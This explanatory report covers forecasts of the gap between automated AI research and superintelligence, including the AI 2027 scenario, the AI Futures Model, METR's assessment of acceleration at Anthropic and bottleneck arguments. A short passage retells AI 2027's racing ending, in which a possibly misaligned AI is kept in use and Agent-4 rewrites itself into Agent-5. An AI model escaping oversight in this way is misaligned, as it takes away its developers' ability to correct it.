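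Better taste can keep raising uplift even if the number of chips is fixed, because a researcher who chooses experiments that are twice as informative learns twice as much from the same chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland see no sign of a limit near the level of the best human researchers, and guess that an AI could eventually choose experiments at least 1,000 times as well. However, their survey covers only differences between people, and a gap of 3.25 times between two people doesn't show how much better than both of them an AI could be.

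### Agent-3, Agent-4 and Agent-5

AI 2027 has two endings. In the racing ending, a committee votes to keep using an AI despite signs that it is misaligned. The dates in that ending are close to the forecast's medians for every milestone except the last.

| Milestone | Forecast median (80% range) | Racing ending | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 | Agent-3 |
| SAR | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | August 2027 | Agent-4, introduced in September |
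| SIAR | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | November 2027 | Agent-5 |
| ASI | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | December 2027 | Agent-5 |

In AI 2027, OpenBrain builds Agent-3 in March 2027 after two advances. The first lets the AI reason in long strings of numbers, which carry much more information than the words it used before. The second trains it to give immediate answers to problems that previously took it a lot of computation. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working 30 times as fast. Research speeds up only fourfold, because the company still needs human research taste and has limited computing power for experiments.

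With coding automated, OpenBrain quickly builds exercises that teach Agent-3 to direct research. By June uplift is 10, and most of the staff can no longer contribute. Removing all the humans would still halve the speed of research, so Agent-3 is not yet a SAR. The company chooses to keep improving its AI with near-continuous reinforcement learning instead of starting new giant training runs. Uplift reaches 25 in August.

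OpenBrain makes Agent-4 by training a copy of Agent-3 much further, with better learning algorithms. In September, each copy of Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed. Uplift is also about 50, so a week of research brings about a year of algorithmic progress.

Agent-4 then works out how its own neural network operates and rewrites much of it as a simpler, more efficient program. The result, in November, is Agent-5, the first SIAR. The scenario dates ASI to December but introduces no new system for it. Agent-5 keeps improving, and by mid-2028 it is far beyond the best humans in every field.

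The racing ending therefore takes nine months from SC to ASI, four months less than the forecast's median. Kokotajlo and Lifland fixed the scenario's dates before they finished adjusting the forecast. Lifland told AXRP that changing the speed of the takeoff would have required a lot of rewriting, so the forecast mainly explains the team's reasoning and affected only the relative timing of the milestones. Scott Alexander, who wrote much of the scenario's final text, summarizes it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. His summary gives early 2028 for superintelligence, which is closer to the forecast.

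The scenario also assumes that OpenBrain's computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, whereas the forecast holds it fixed. AI 2027 adds in a note that progress during 2027 could plausibly be about five times slower or faster than in the story. The story's year of progress could therefore take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

### How uncertain the forecast is

In December 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland added a warning that the forecast relies substantially on intuition, because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate from. The AI Futures Project replaced the forecast with a more detailed model the same month.

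Lifland considers the human-only times the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard even to know how to ask about them. Researchers at AI companies can estimate from experience how much fewer chips would slow their work, but nobody has experience of building a superintelligence with a fixed set of chips and no help from AI, and people might never manage it. Kokotajlo came up with some of these times, and Lifland roughly extrapolated them to the later milestones.

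The very wide date range for ASI comes from these inputs. With the forecast's uplifts, 380 years of human-only research between SAR and SIAR would take about six years, while a million years of it between SIAR and ASI would take about 1,700. Kokotajlo and Lifland think a million is probably too high for the top of the range, but that software progress on fixed chips could conceivably slow dramatically before ASI.

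This range leaves out some of the uncertainty, because the simulation varies the human-only times but not the uplifts. If every uplift were half as large, every step would take twice as long. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch expected the step from SAR to SIAR to take people 11.5 years, less than the 19 years in the main forecast, but they expected it to take a year with AI. So they expected AI to make this research about 12 times as fast, compared with about 64 times in the main forecast.

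The assumption of fixed chips probably makes the forecast too slow, since a company that gained chips during the year could run more experiments and train larger systems. The assumed date for the SC has the opposite effect, because Lifland expects a faster takeoff if automated coding arrives early. An early arrival would suggest that new abilities require relatively little computation and algorithmic progress, so a forecast that starts in March 2027 should give a shorter takeoff than one that starts in 2032. Lifland told AXRP that his median time from an automated coder (AC) to ASI, across all possible arrival dates for the AC, was two years, with about a 20% chance of more than ten.

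### How the 2025 predictions turned out

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. Progress on the measures it could quantify had been about 65% as fast as predicted. By July 2026, a preliminary estimate based on more data was about 75%.

These figures average across different categories of prediction. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion, while its valuation was well behind. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead of the categories gave 75% even in February, but the group did not want the seven predictions about computing power to dominate. Uplift, the measure that matters most for takeoff, was behind, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025.

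The group then recalculated the scenario's dates for the slower pace. In AI 2027, the takeoff lasts from about the beginning to the end of 2027, or from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, it would last from about 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group also expected the growth of training compute and research staff to slow down, and adjusting for that moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Without that adjustment, the July figure of 75% would give a takeoff from about August 2027 to the end of 2028.

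The start date in this calculation is better supported than the length of the takeoff. Slow progress in 2025 is a reason to expect automated coding later. But doubling the takeoff to about two years also assumes that the same ratio will hold once AI does the research, and no prediction about 2025 could test that assumption.

By the end of 2026, even the later start date looked doubtful. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in November that, if METR's recent estimates for Anthropic were right, AI was already accelerating progress by as much as AI 2027 had depicted for five months later. They all now thought a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development substantially.

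## How does the AI Futures Model estimate the gap?

The AI Futures Model, which replaced the AI 2027 forecast in December 2025, simulates AI research from today's systems to superintelligence (ASI) and recalculates AI's contribution to that research as it goes. It does not depend on guesses about how long people would need to build each successive AI. With Lifland's median inputs, it gives a slower takeoff than AI 2027, mainly because of its estimate of how fast AI's research taste improves, a rate that no one has measured well.

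### Three stages

The first stage ends with the automated coder (AC). The forecasters extend the trend in METR's time horizon to the length at which they guess AI could replace a company's programmers. In December 2025, Kokotajlo guessed that this would require AI to succeed 80% of the time on coding tasks that take a person three years.

The model then adjusts the trend for three reasons. Growth in chips and staff may slow, AI is already speeding up some research, and each doubling of the time horizon may be easier than the last. The AI Futures Project expects easier doublings because an AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady exponential growth never reaches.

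The second stage runs from the AC to the superhuman AI researcher (SAR). AI does all the coding in this stage, but experiments still need chips, and someone still has to choose which experiments to run. The group estimates that unlimited coding labour on the same chips would make research between 2 and 201 times as fast (90% range). AIs also start to replace the researchers whose taste they surpass, beginning with the weakest. The company's average taste therefore rises slowly at first, then faster once AI is better than nearly everyone. With Kokotajlo's inputs, AI matches the median researcher's taste at about the time it makes coding ten times as fast.

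In the third stage, AI does all the research and its taste keeps improving beyond the human range. Better coding helps less and less, because chips limit how many experiments the company can run. Whether progress accelerates on a fixed set of chips then depends mostly on taste.

### When better taste is enough

The model uses three quantities:

- **Research effort** is research taste multiplied by the rate at which the company gets experiments done. A company that runs the same experiments but learns twice as much from each has doubled its research effort.
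- **Research stock** is all the research effort so far, added up.
- **Software efficiency**, S, is the software part of effective compute.

The equation that connects them is

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × research effort

Over time, this makes S grow in proportion to the research stock raised to the power 1/β, so each tenfold gain in efficiency takes 10^β times as much research as the last.

More efficient software also produces AI with better taste. If the number of chips and the rate of experiments stay fixed, each tenfold gain in efficiency multiplies research effort by 10^m. Progress accelerates when m is greater than β, because effort then grows faster than the work required. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity.

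In Lifland's median case, a tenfold gain in efficiency makes research effort 1.77 times as large (m = 0.248). But the next tenfold gain requires 2.07 times as much work (β = 0.315), so it takes about 17% longer than the one before.

The group usually counts doublings of uplift instead. With these numbers, AI's taste doubles when software becomes about 16 times as efficient. Compared with the previous doubling, each one takes

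b = 2^(β/m) / 2 ≈ 1.2 times as long

This is the earlier formula for b with r equal to m/β, or about 0.79. Successive doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations. In 17%, they speed up at least as much as in the AI 2027 forecast, where each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last.

### Why m and β are uncertain

The value of β reflects how much software has improved for a given growth in research. At 0.315, doubling the research stock makes software about nine times as efficient. The AI Futures Project calls its estimate fairly aggressive, meaning it favours a fast takeoff. Kwa's simpler model uses a range of 0.3 to 1. At the middle of that range, with m unchanged, each doubling would take about three times as long as the last. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes much of the disagreement among experts to flawed data behind such estimates.

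The value of m combines two guesses. One is how much research taste, the amount learned from each experiment, varies between researchers. In the model, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher. That percentile is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5.

The other guess is how fast AI's research taste improves on that scale. The group had no record of AI's research taste over time, so it looked at how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other measures. The median inputs imply that AI gains about 1.35 standard deviations with each tenfold increase in effective compute. With β at 0.315, AI would have to gain about 1.7 standard deviations per tenfold increase for improvements in taste alone to keep progress from slowing down.

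Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a slightly lower guess of about 1.2 standard deviations, "with huge error bars". It also assumes that the same increase in effective compute allows three times as many copies, each running 1.25 times as fast. Both guesses are below 1.7, but the slowdown would become an acceleration if the AI Futures Project's guess were only about 27% too low.

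Lifland told AXRP that how quickly AI's research taste improves was the most important input for judging whether a fast intelligence explosion would happen, and that essentially no one had studied it publicly. Tests on current systems would also leave uncertainty about superhuman taste. If the pattern among human researchers continued beyond the human range, an AI with taste nine standard deviations above the median researcher's would learn about 45 times as much from each experiment.

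### The forecasts in years

These are Lifland's forecasts of the time from AC to ASI, from the December 2025 model and from his own judgement after allowing for what it leaves out:

| | Model with Lifland's inputs | Lifland's own view |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Chance of less than 3 years | 43% | 60% |
| Median | 5 years | 2 years |

The two-year median and Lifland's 20% chance of more than ten years both come from the AXRP interview. The interview appeared in August 2026 but reflects his views from early 2026, before the group's April update. Kokotajlo's corresponding median was about a year and a half.

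Lifland expects a faster takeoff than the model gives, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy. These effects take longer than software improvements, so they matter most when improvements in research taste alone can't sustain an intelligence explosion. In that case, ASI might still arrive within three years. He also expects companies with vast amounts of AI labour to choose research that needs fewer chips.

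According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, in January 2026 his own median for the AC was about 1.5 years later than the model's, and his median for top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) was about 1.5 years earlier. These adjustments make his gap between the two milestones about three years shorter than the model's.

Kokotajlo also moved some probability from slow takeoffs to fast ones. He considered the AI Futures Model the best existing model of an intelligence explosion, but trusted its estimates of takeoff speed less than its estimates of the date of automation. He thought disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more at that stage than evidence about particular inputs.

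All these times start at the AC, so the gap from SAR to ASI is shorter. That gap is as short as a few months in some simulations, but in others the intelligence explosion dies down and ASI arrives only once more chips are available.

As with AI 2027's steps, the medians are not additive. Lifland told AXRP that his median dates for the AC and TED-AI were about three years apart, but his median for the time between them was 1.25 years.

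### Why the model is slower than AI 2027

The two forecasts can be compared directly from the superhuman coder (SC) onward. The new model gives a 38% chance of reaching ASI from there at least as quickly as the AI 2027 forecast's median. (The share of simulations with accelerating doublings is also 38%, but it measures something else.)

The AI Futures Project attributes most of the difference between the old forecast and the new model to how fast AI's taste improves. The old forecast had its own estimate of how much better top researchers are than median ones, and the new model's β already favours a fast takeoff. Only the historical evidence on how AI moves through the human range points strongly to a slower one. To match the old forecast with β at 0.315, m would have to be about 0.63, two and a half times the median estimate.

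The new model also lets the number of chips grow, because a company would keep buying them during a takeoff that lasted for years. More chips allow more experiments, and larger training runs produce AI with better taste.

This can keep progress fast even when m is below β. If a company with a SAR doubles its training compute every year, then in the model's equations, counting only the effect on taste, the logarithm of software efficiency eventually grows m/(β − m), or about 3.7, times as fast as the logarithm of training compute. Software then becomes about 13 times as efficient each year. Progress continues at this steady rate without accelerating, and many simulations without a taste-only singularity still reach ASI quickly.

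Growing compute therefore makes the outcomes less extreme than in the AI 2027 forecast, where software progress either took off by itself or could stall for very long. The AI Futures Project thinks the new model still underestimates the chance of a takeoff within ten years, because its chip supply grows without help from AI.

The forecast also depends on when automation arrives. Among simulations that reach the SC in 2027, 35% have doublings that speed up more sharply than in the AI 2027 forecast, about twice the share among all simulations. Some inputs make AI more helpful both before and after that point, and the forecasters also assumed that fast progress in coding tends to go with fast progress in taste. But Kokotajlo was not sure that earlier automation would mean a faster takeoff. If automation came late, companies would have far more chips by then, and the takeoff might be extremely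 fast.

### One parameter can move the date by decades

In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026), Kwa criticised the AI Futures Model's reliance on the time horizon. One of the model's 33 parameters sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. Kwa found that changing this parameter could move the forecast date of the AC from 2028 to 2049. He thought the time horizon was too poorly defined to settle the parameter's value, and that direct measures such as uplift would narrow the range of dates.

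This parameter mainly affects the date of automation, but it can also change the gap. In one test of the December model, each doubling of the time horizon at first took 10% less time than the one before, and ASI followed the AC by 2.7 years. When every doubling took equally long, the AC arrived later and the gap grew to more than four years. This seems to be mainly because the model's chip supply grows more slowly in later decades.

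Kwa's alternative has eight parameters and doesn't use the time horizon. It also doesn't treat research taste as a separate skill, so he offers it as a forecast of when automation arrives, not of what follows. He made it conservative by assuming that AI never automates the last fraction of research, but most of his simulations still produce 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035. Extremely powerful AI might therefore arrive on a moderate schedule even if m is below β and no system ever fully meets the definition of a SAR.

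### What changed in 2026

The first update moved the date of automation earlier but barely changed the gap. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the AC from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had kept the time horizon growing quickly, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one. Their medians for TED-AI moved about a year and a half earlier as well. The only changes to takeoff itself were minor and made Kokotajlo's slightly faster.

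In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to date the AC, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on how much AI speeds up coding. For the second, Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making coding twice as fast and that an AC would make it 20 times as fast. He assumed that the extra speed (the speed-up minus 1) doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the AC in May 2028.

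All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which partly answers Kwa's criticism. The forecasters acknowledged they might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. After other adjustments, their medians for the AC were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland, assuming development goes as fast as technically feasible.

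The August update also changed the forecast of what happens after automation in two ways, with opposite effects. Earlier versions assumed that every software improvement takes effect immediately, but a company has to train a new model with a better algorithm before the algorithm improves its models. The new version simulates the leading company's training run. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that this makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. The change also partly addresses Ord's point that improvements come in cycles that take time.

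The other change was a higher estimate of how fast AI's taste improves. A forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research led Lifland to raise his estimates and influenced Halstead's, while Kokotajlo's were already high. The last two columns below show what their estimates would imply if β stayed at 0.315 and m rose in proportion to the rate at which AI's taste improves.

| Forecaster | AI's rate of improvement in taste (model input) | Best researcher's taste, compared with the median | Implied m | Each doubling, compared with the last |
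|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 2.1 | 3.7 times | 0.25 | About 20% longer |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 2.3 | 4 times | 0.29 | 7% longer |
| Halstead, August 2026 | 2.69 | 4.35 times | 0.36 | 8% shorter |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 3 | About 4 times | 0.38 | 11% shorter |

So three forecasters using the same model disagree about whether to expect slowdown or acceleration, although their estimates are not very far apart. The evaluation begins to measure taste directly. Halstead mentions a preliminary result in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts, but only on tasks with checkable answers. The research choices that matter most may be harder to score.

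Halstead also adjusted the simulated times from AC to TED-AI by hand. He capped each time at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, with equal probability, to allow for AI speeding up chip production. He also gave each a 25% chance of a six-month minimum, to allow for unknown delays. He reasoned that real research has many more steps than the model, and that the group had overlooked retraining time until recently, so it might be overlooking other delays.

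## What does measured acceleration at AI companies say about the gap?

Every takeoff model needs a figure for how much AI already speeds up AI research, and until late 2026 outsiders mostly had to guess. That November, METR published an estimate based on eleven weeks inside Anthropic. METR found that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. As a result, several forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027. The finding is much weaker evidence about how soon superintelligence (ASI) would follow.

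### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR sent the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the company from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

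The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. METR compared how fast the index rose from October 2025 onward with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| What METR estimated | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Growth of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
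| The same, across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same, with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the old pace, making nearly two years of progress in one. METR suggests that the lower figure of 1.4 may be due to Anthropic's earlier results being understated, or to its models being less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. Recent models also score near the maximum on many of the tests, which makes further progress harder to measure.

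It matters whether the acceleration is a single jump or a steeper slope, because a jump from a new family of models happens once, whereas a steeper slope could be the start of a feedback loop. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos model and no other change in pace. METR's data on internal models count against that reading. But *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a reader's note on the forum LessWrong, replots the same graph and finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits well.

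METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. Epoch AI found that progress on its own index had already sped up by 90% in April 2024, at about the time companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. METR's comparison period begins at almost the same time, so the new acceleration comes on top of that one. Still, the 2024 case suggests that a new training method can nearly double the pace of progress without AI doing much of the research.

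Readers can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said this information could speed up its competitors. METR acknowledges that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even the full version might not settle whether the figure is right.

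Anthropic's own estimates were similar. In August it stated publicly that AI was speeding up its progress, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. These figures all come from one company's data, so their agreement is only modest support.

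### From twice the pace to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that they now work about ten times as fast. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her calculation goes as follows:

1. **Software has to more than double its pace.** Training compute is not growing faster than before, so software has to provide all the extra growth in effective compute. Cotra estimates that it must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and widens this to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
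2. **Labour has to grow by the square of that.** Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so that research output is proportional to the square root of their product. With no extra chips, 2 to 3 times as much research requires about 4 to 9 times as much labour.
3. **The speed-up has to keep rising.** Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while Anthropic hires people at roughly the old rate. After several months, AI has to provide more than the original 4 to 9 times just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's guess for today is about 10.

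The first step depends on how much of the earlier growth came from software. If half did, software must improve three times as fast for total growth to double. The table gives results for other shares and varies the second assumption too.

| Software's share of earlier growth | Software pace needed | Labour needed, if labour and chips matter equally | Labour needed, if labour counts for two-thirds |
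|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 3 times | 9 times | 5.2 times |
| Two-thirds | 2.5 times | 6.3 times | 4 times |
| Nine-tenths | 2.1 times | 4.5 times | 3.1 times |

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. If he is right, the last row may be closest to Anthropic's situation, and the speed-up needed at the start was near the bottom of Cotra's range.

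The third step could raise the number to 10. Suppose software efficiency normally triples each year, but has improved 2.5 times as fast for the past six months. Software is now about 2.3 times as efficient as it would have been on the old trend. Under the AI Futures Project's estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find (β = 0.315), keeping up the faster pace takes 1.3 times as much research effort, and therefore 1.7 times as much labour. This raises the required speed-up from 6.3 to about 10.5. If the faster pace had lasted a full year, the required speed-up would be nearly 18.

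A tenfold speed-up is worth more than a tenfold increase in staff, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. Cotra compares the speed-up to a bubble in which each researcher experiences ten days for every day outside. If labour and chips matter equally, a tenfold speed-up gives an uplift of only about 3 (the square root of 10), a little below the 4 that AI 2027 depicted for March 2027.

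Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her result. But such reports are weak evidence. In May METR criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and said its own research had found it hard to get accurate answers to such questions. Kwa's calculation from merged code supports only a figure above 2, though it counts just coding agents.

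In August, AI did 26% of Anthropic's research work with only high-level supervision, which gives another check on Cotra's tenfold figure. If AI did that part instantly and gave no help with the rest, staff would work only 1.35 times as fast. For them to work ten times as fast, AI would also have to speed up the other 74%, which people supervise more closely, more than sevenfold. This is possible, since AI may do most of that work while people check it. But METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers described "signs of life". Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain and thinks a substantially higher or lower figure is plausible.

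### How forecasters responded

The assessment surprised even people who expected fast progress. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year. The AI Futures Project calculated that METR's estimates imply AI alone is raising the pace to 1.7 times the historical one. The project's August model had put the chance of a speedup that large from AI in November below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which were the most aggressive in the group.

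Five days after METR's assessment, Lifland and colleagues published new forecasts. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds that a SAR would arrive before 2029. Barring a deliberate slowdown, all of the forecasters now expect one during 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028. The group used several methods:

| Method | Forecast for the SAR |
|---|---|
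| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research work that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much uplift each point on the capabilities index adds | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | Sometime in 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, filtered to match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

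These methods agree fairly well, but most of them start from the same data about one company. The first four also extend a trend in a straight line, which ignores any further speed-up from automation, so the SAR could come earlier. On the other hand, staff may be exaggerating how much AI helps them.

For the last method, the forecasters ran their existing model and kept only the simulations in which AI sped up progress by about as much as METR estimated. Those simulations reach a SAR very soon, partly because AI's research taste in them is already high. In the median case, it matched a median researcher's in September 2026, which is somewhat at odds with METR's finding about the limits of AI's contributions. When the forecasters also required a 1.2-times speed-up in May, the predicted dates moved later.

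Filtering assumes that the model is right and that an unlikely combination of its inputs turned out to be true. But when a model gives less than a 4% chance to something that then happens, its structure may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues considered several explanations for the miss and reached no strong conclusion. The February 2027 forecast is therefore less reliable than the model's detail might suggest, and the group does not base its own forecasts on filtering alone.

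The new forecasts also imply that TED-AI could follow the SAR quickly. If a forecaster gives a 75% chance of a SAR by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance of TED-AI by then, and assumes that TED-AI can't come first, then TED-AI also arrives by that date in two-thirds of the cases where the SAR does. This short interval comes from the forecasters' model and their judgement. METR's data do not directly support it, because people were still directing the research when METR measured it.

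Davidson's toy model, as Lifland and colleagues describe it, predicts superintelligence in around a year if software progress alone can sustain an intelligence explosion. In that case, a SAR would have to arrive in 2027. The prediction assumes that software progress can sustain the explosion, so it isn't evidence that it can. Cotra's headline forecast is also conditional. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

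The writer Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolated Anthropic's automation figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that automation could plausibly be almost complete by the end of that year. Mowshowitz changed his own expectations only slightly. He had already made the major changes because people at the companies had been saying openly that progress was accelerating. He also acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that a bottleneck could appear.

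### Why the dates moved more than the gap

Tom Davidson draws a weaker conclusion about the gap than about the date of automation. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he calls the assessment strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, because AI is better at research, and improving faster, than he had realised. He considers it only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow.

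Davidson reasons through a feedback loop in which more capable AI provides more research labour, more labour produces more research, and more research produces more capable AI. He is now much more confident in the first link, because a moderate rise on the capabilities index came with a large increase in research labour.

On the second link, the data rule out some pessimistic views. If chips limited research so strictly that extra labour hardly mattered, progress could not have doubled while computing power grew at its usual rate. But chips could still become the limit later, when there is far more labour to use them. On the third link, some of the recent acceleration may have come from progress getting easier, for example through reinforcement learning. That would mean research brings larger gains than he had thought, but if AI's labour caused most of the acceleration, his view should change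 only slightly.

Davidson concludes that it is still uncertain whether progress would keep accelerating after full automation. Even if it did not, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast.

The length of the gap depends heavily on whether the speed-up is steady or compounding. Suppose a SAR arrives at the end of 2027, and superintelligence would take another ten years at the 2024–2025 pace. If the pace stays at three times that level, the gap is three years and four months. If it starts there and doubles every six months, the gap is 15 months. METR's measurements up to October 2026 are compatible with both scenarios.

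METR's central estimate is for well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and answers that a computer or person can easily check. Superintelligence also requires skills that are much harder to score, such as choosing research directions, and METR is uncertain how well its figures reflect broader real-world ability. If progress compounds only on tasks with checkable answers, companies could get a very good AI programmer well before an AI that no longer needs human researchers.

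Outside the tests, public discoveries have accelerated more in some fields than in others. METR's *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, examines whether people and AI are finding new things faster. By August, discoveries of software security flaws had accelerated sharply and new mathematical results somewhat, but optimizations, such as more efficient algorithms, had not sped up dramatically. Optimization is probably the closest of the three to AI research, and so the most relevant to the gap. But the note covers only public discoveries, and a company that found a much better training algorithm would have good reason to keep it secret. The finding on mathematics is also out of date, because AI has sped up that field considerably since August.

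METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This supports the forecasts of a SAR in 2027, which depend on current trends continuing for about that long. The finding is less useful for the period after the SAR, when a company might have a thousand times as much AI labour but only a few times as many chips. Arguments that bottlenecks will eventually limit progress are about that later period. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind METR's finding, so outsiders can't tell how far beyond a year it might apply.

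Kaplan's account gives some support to the idea of a software-driven explosion. He reports that Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates of its training compute have typically been too high. If better algorithms have produced most of the recent gains, AI researchers could keep making progress without ever-larger training runs. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so having a fixed number of chips might slow a company's search for better algorithms.

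In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Davidson uses invented numbers to show how the growth of training runs can inflate estimates of algorithmic progress. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. With the 2025 algorithms, it would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so its algorithms seem to have become 3.3 times as efficient. But some of the new algorithms help more in larger runs. If the company used the new algorithms in a run of the 2025 size, the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match the result, so at that size the new ones are only 2.5 times as efficient.

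Davidson expects this effect to be too small to matter much, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and their training runs grow only a little in that time. It could still matter if the feedback loop is barely strong enough to make progress accelerate. In his hypothetical example, the logarithm of the efficiency gain falls by about a quarter. So does r, the number of doublings in software for each doubling of research, which would reduce an estimate of 1.4 to about 1.07. Each doubling of software would then take 96% as long as the one before instead of 82%, so progress would barely accelerate.

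Companies could measure the size of this effect by training models with their newest algorithms and the previous year's amount of compute. Davidson wants them to publish the results, which would be more direct evidence about the gap than another year of higher test scores.

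## Why do some forecasters expect the gap to last many years?

Forecasters who expect a long gap mostly cite bottlenecks that have not appeared yet. A company with automated researchers could run short of chips for experiments, practice in fields other than AI research, or software improvements to find. Some economists add that the slowest remaining task limits the overall pace of progress.

Critics use these arguments against the same forecasts, but the arguments concern different dates. Suppose AI takes over all AI research in 2028, becomes superintelligent in 2031, and has no dramatic effect on economic growth until 2045. An economist who predicted ordinary growth until 2045 and a forecaster who predicted a three-year gap would both be right.

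### More researchers, the same chips

If a company gets a thousand times as much research labour but no extra chips, how much its research speeds up depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. A researcher who designs one experiment to answer three questions has replaced two experiments with thought, but this is impossible if every idea needs its own large test.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to chips, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more chips per researcher. The usual formula, with labour and chips equally important at the start, is

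research output = (½ K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here K is the computing power for experiments and L is research labour, and both start at 1. Suppose L rises to 1,000 while K stays at 1. If substitution is easy, with σ = 2, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is ½ and output is (½ + ½√1,000)², or about 266 times the original. If substitution is hard, with σ = ½, the exponent is −1 and output is 1/(½ + ½ × 1/1,000), which is just under 2, and even unlimited labour would only double the original output.

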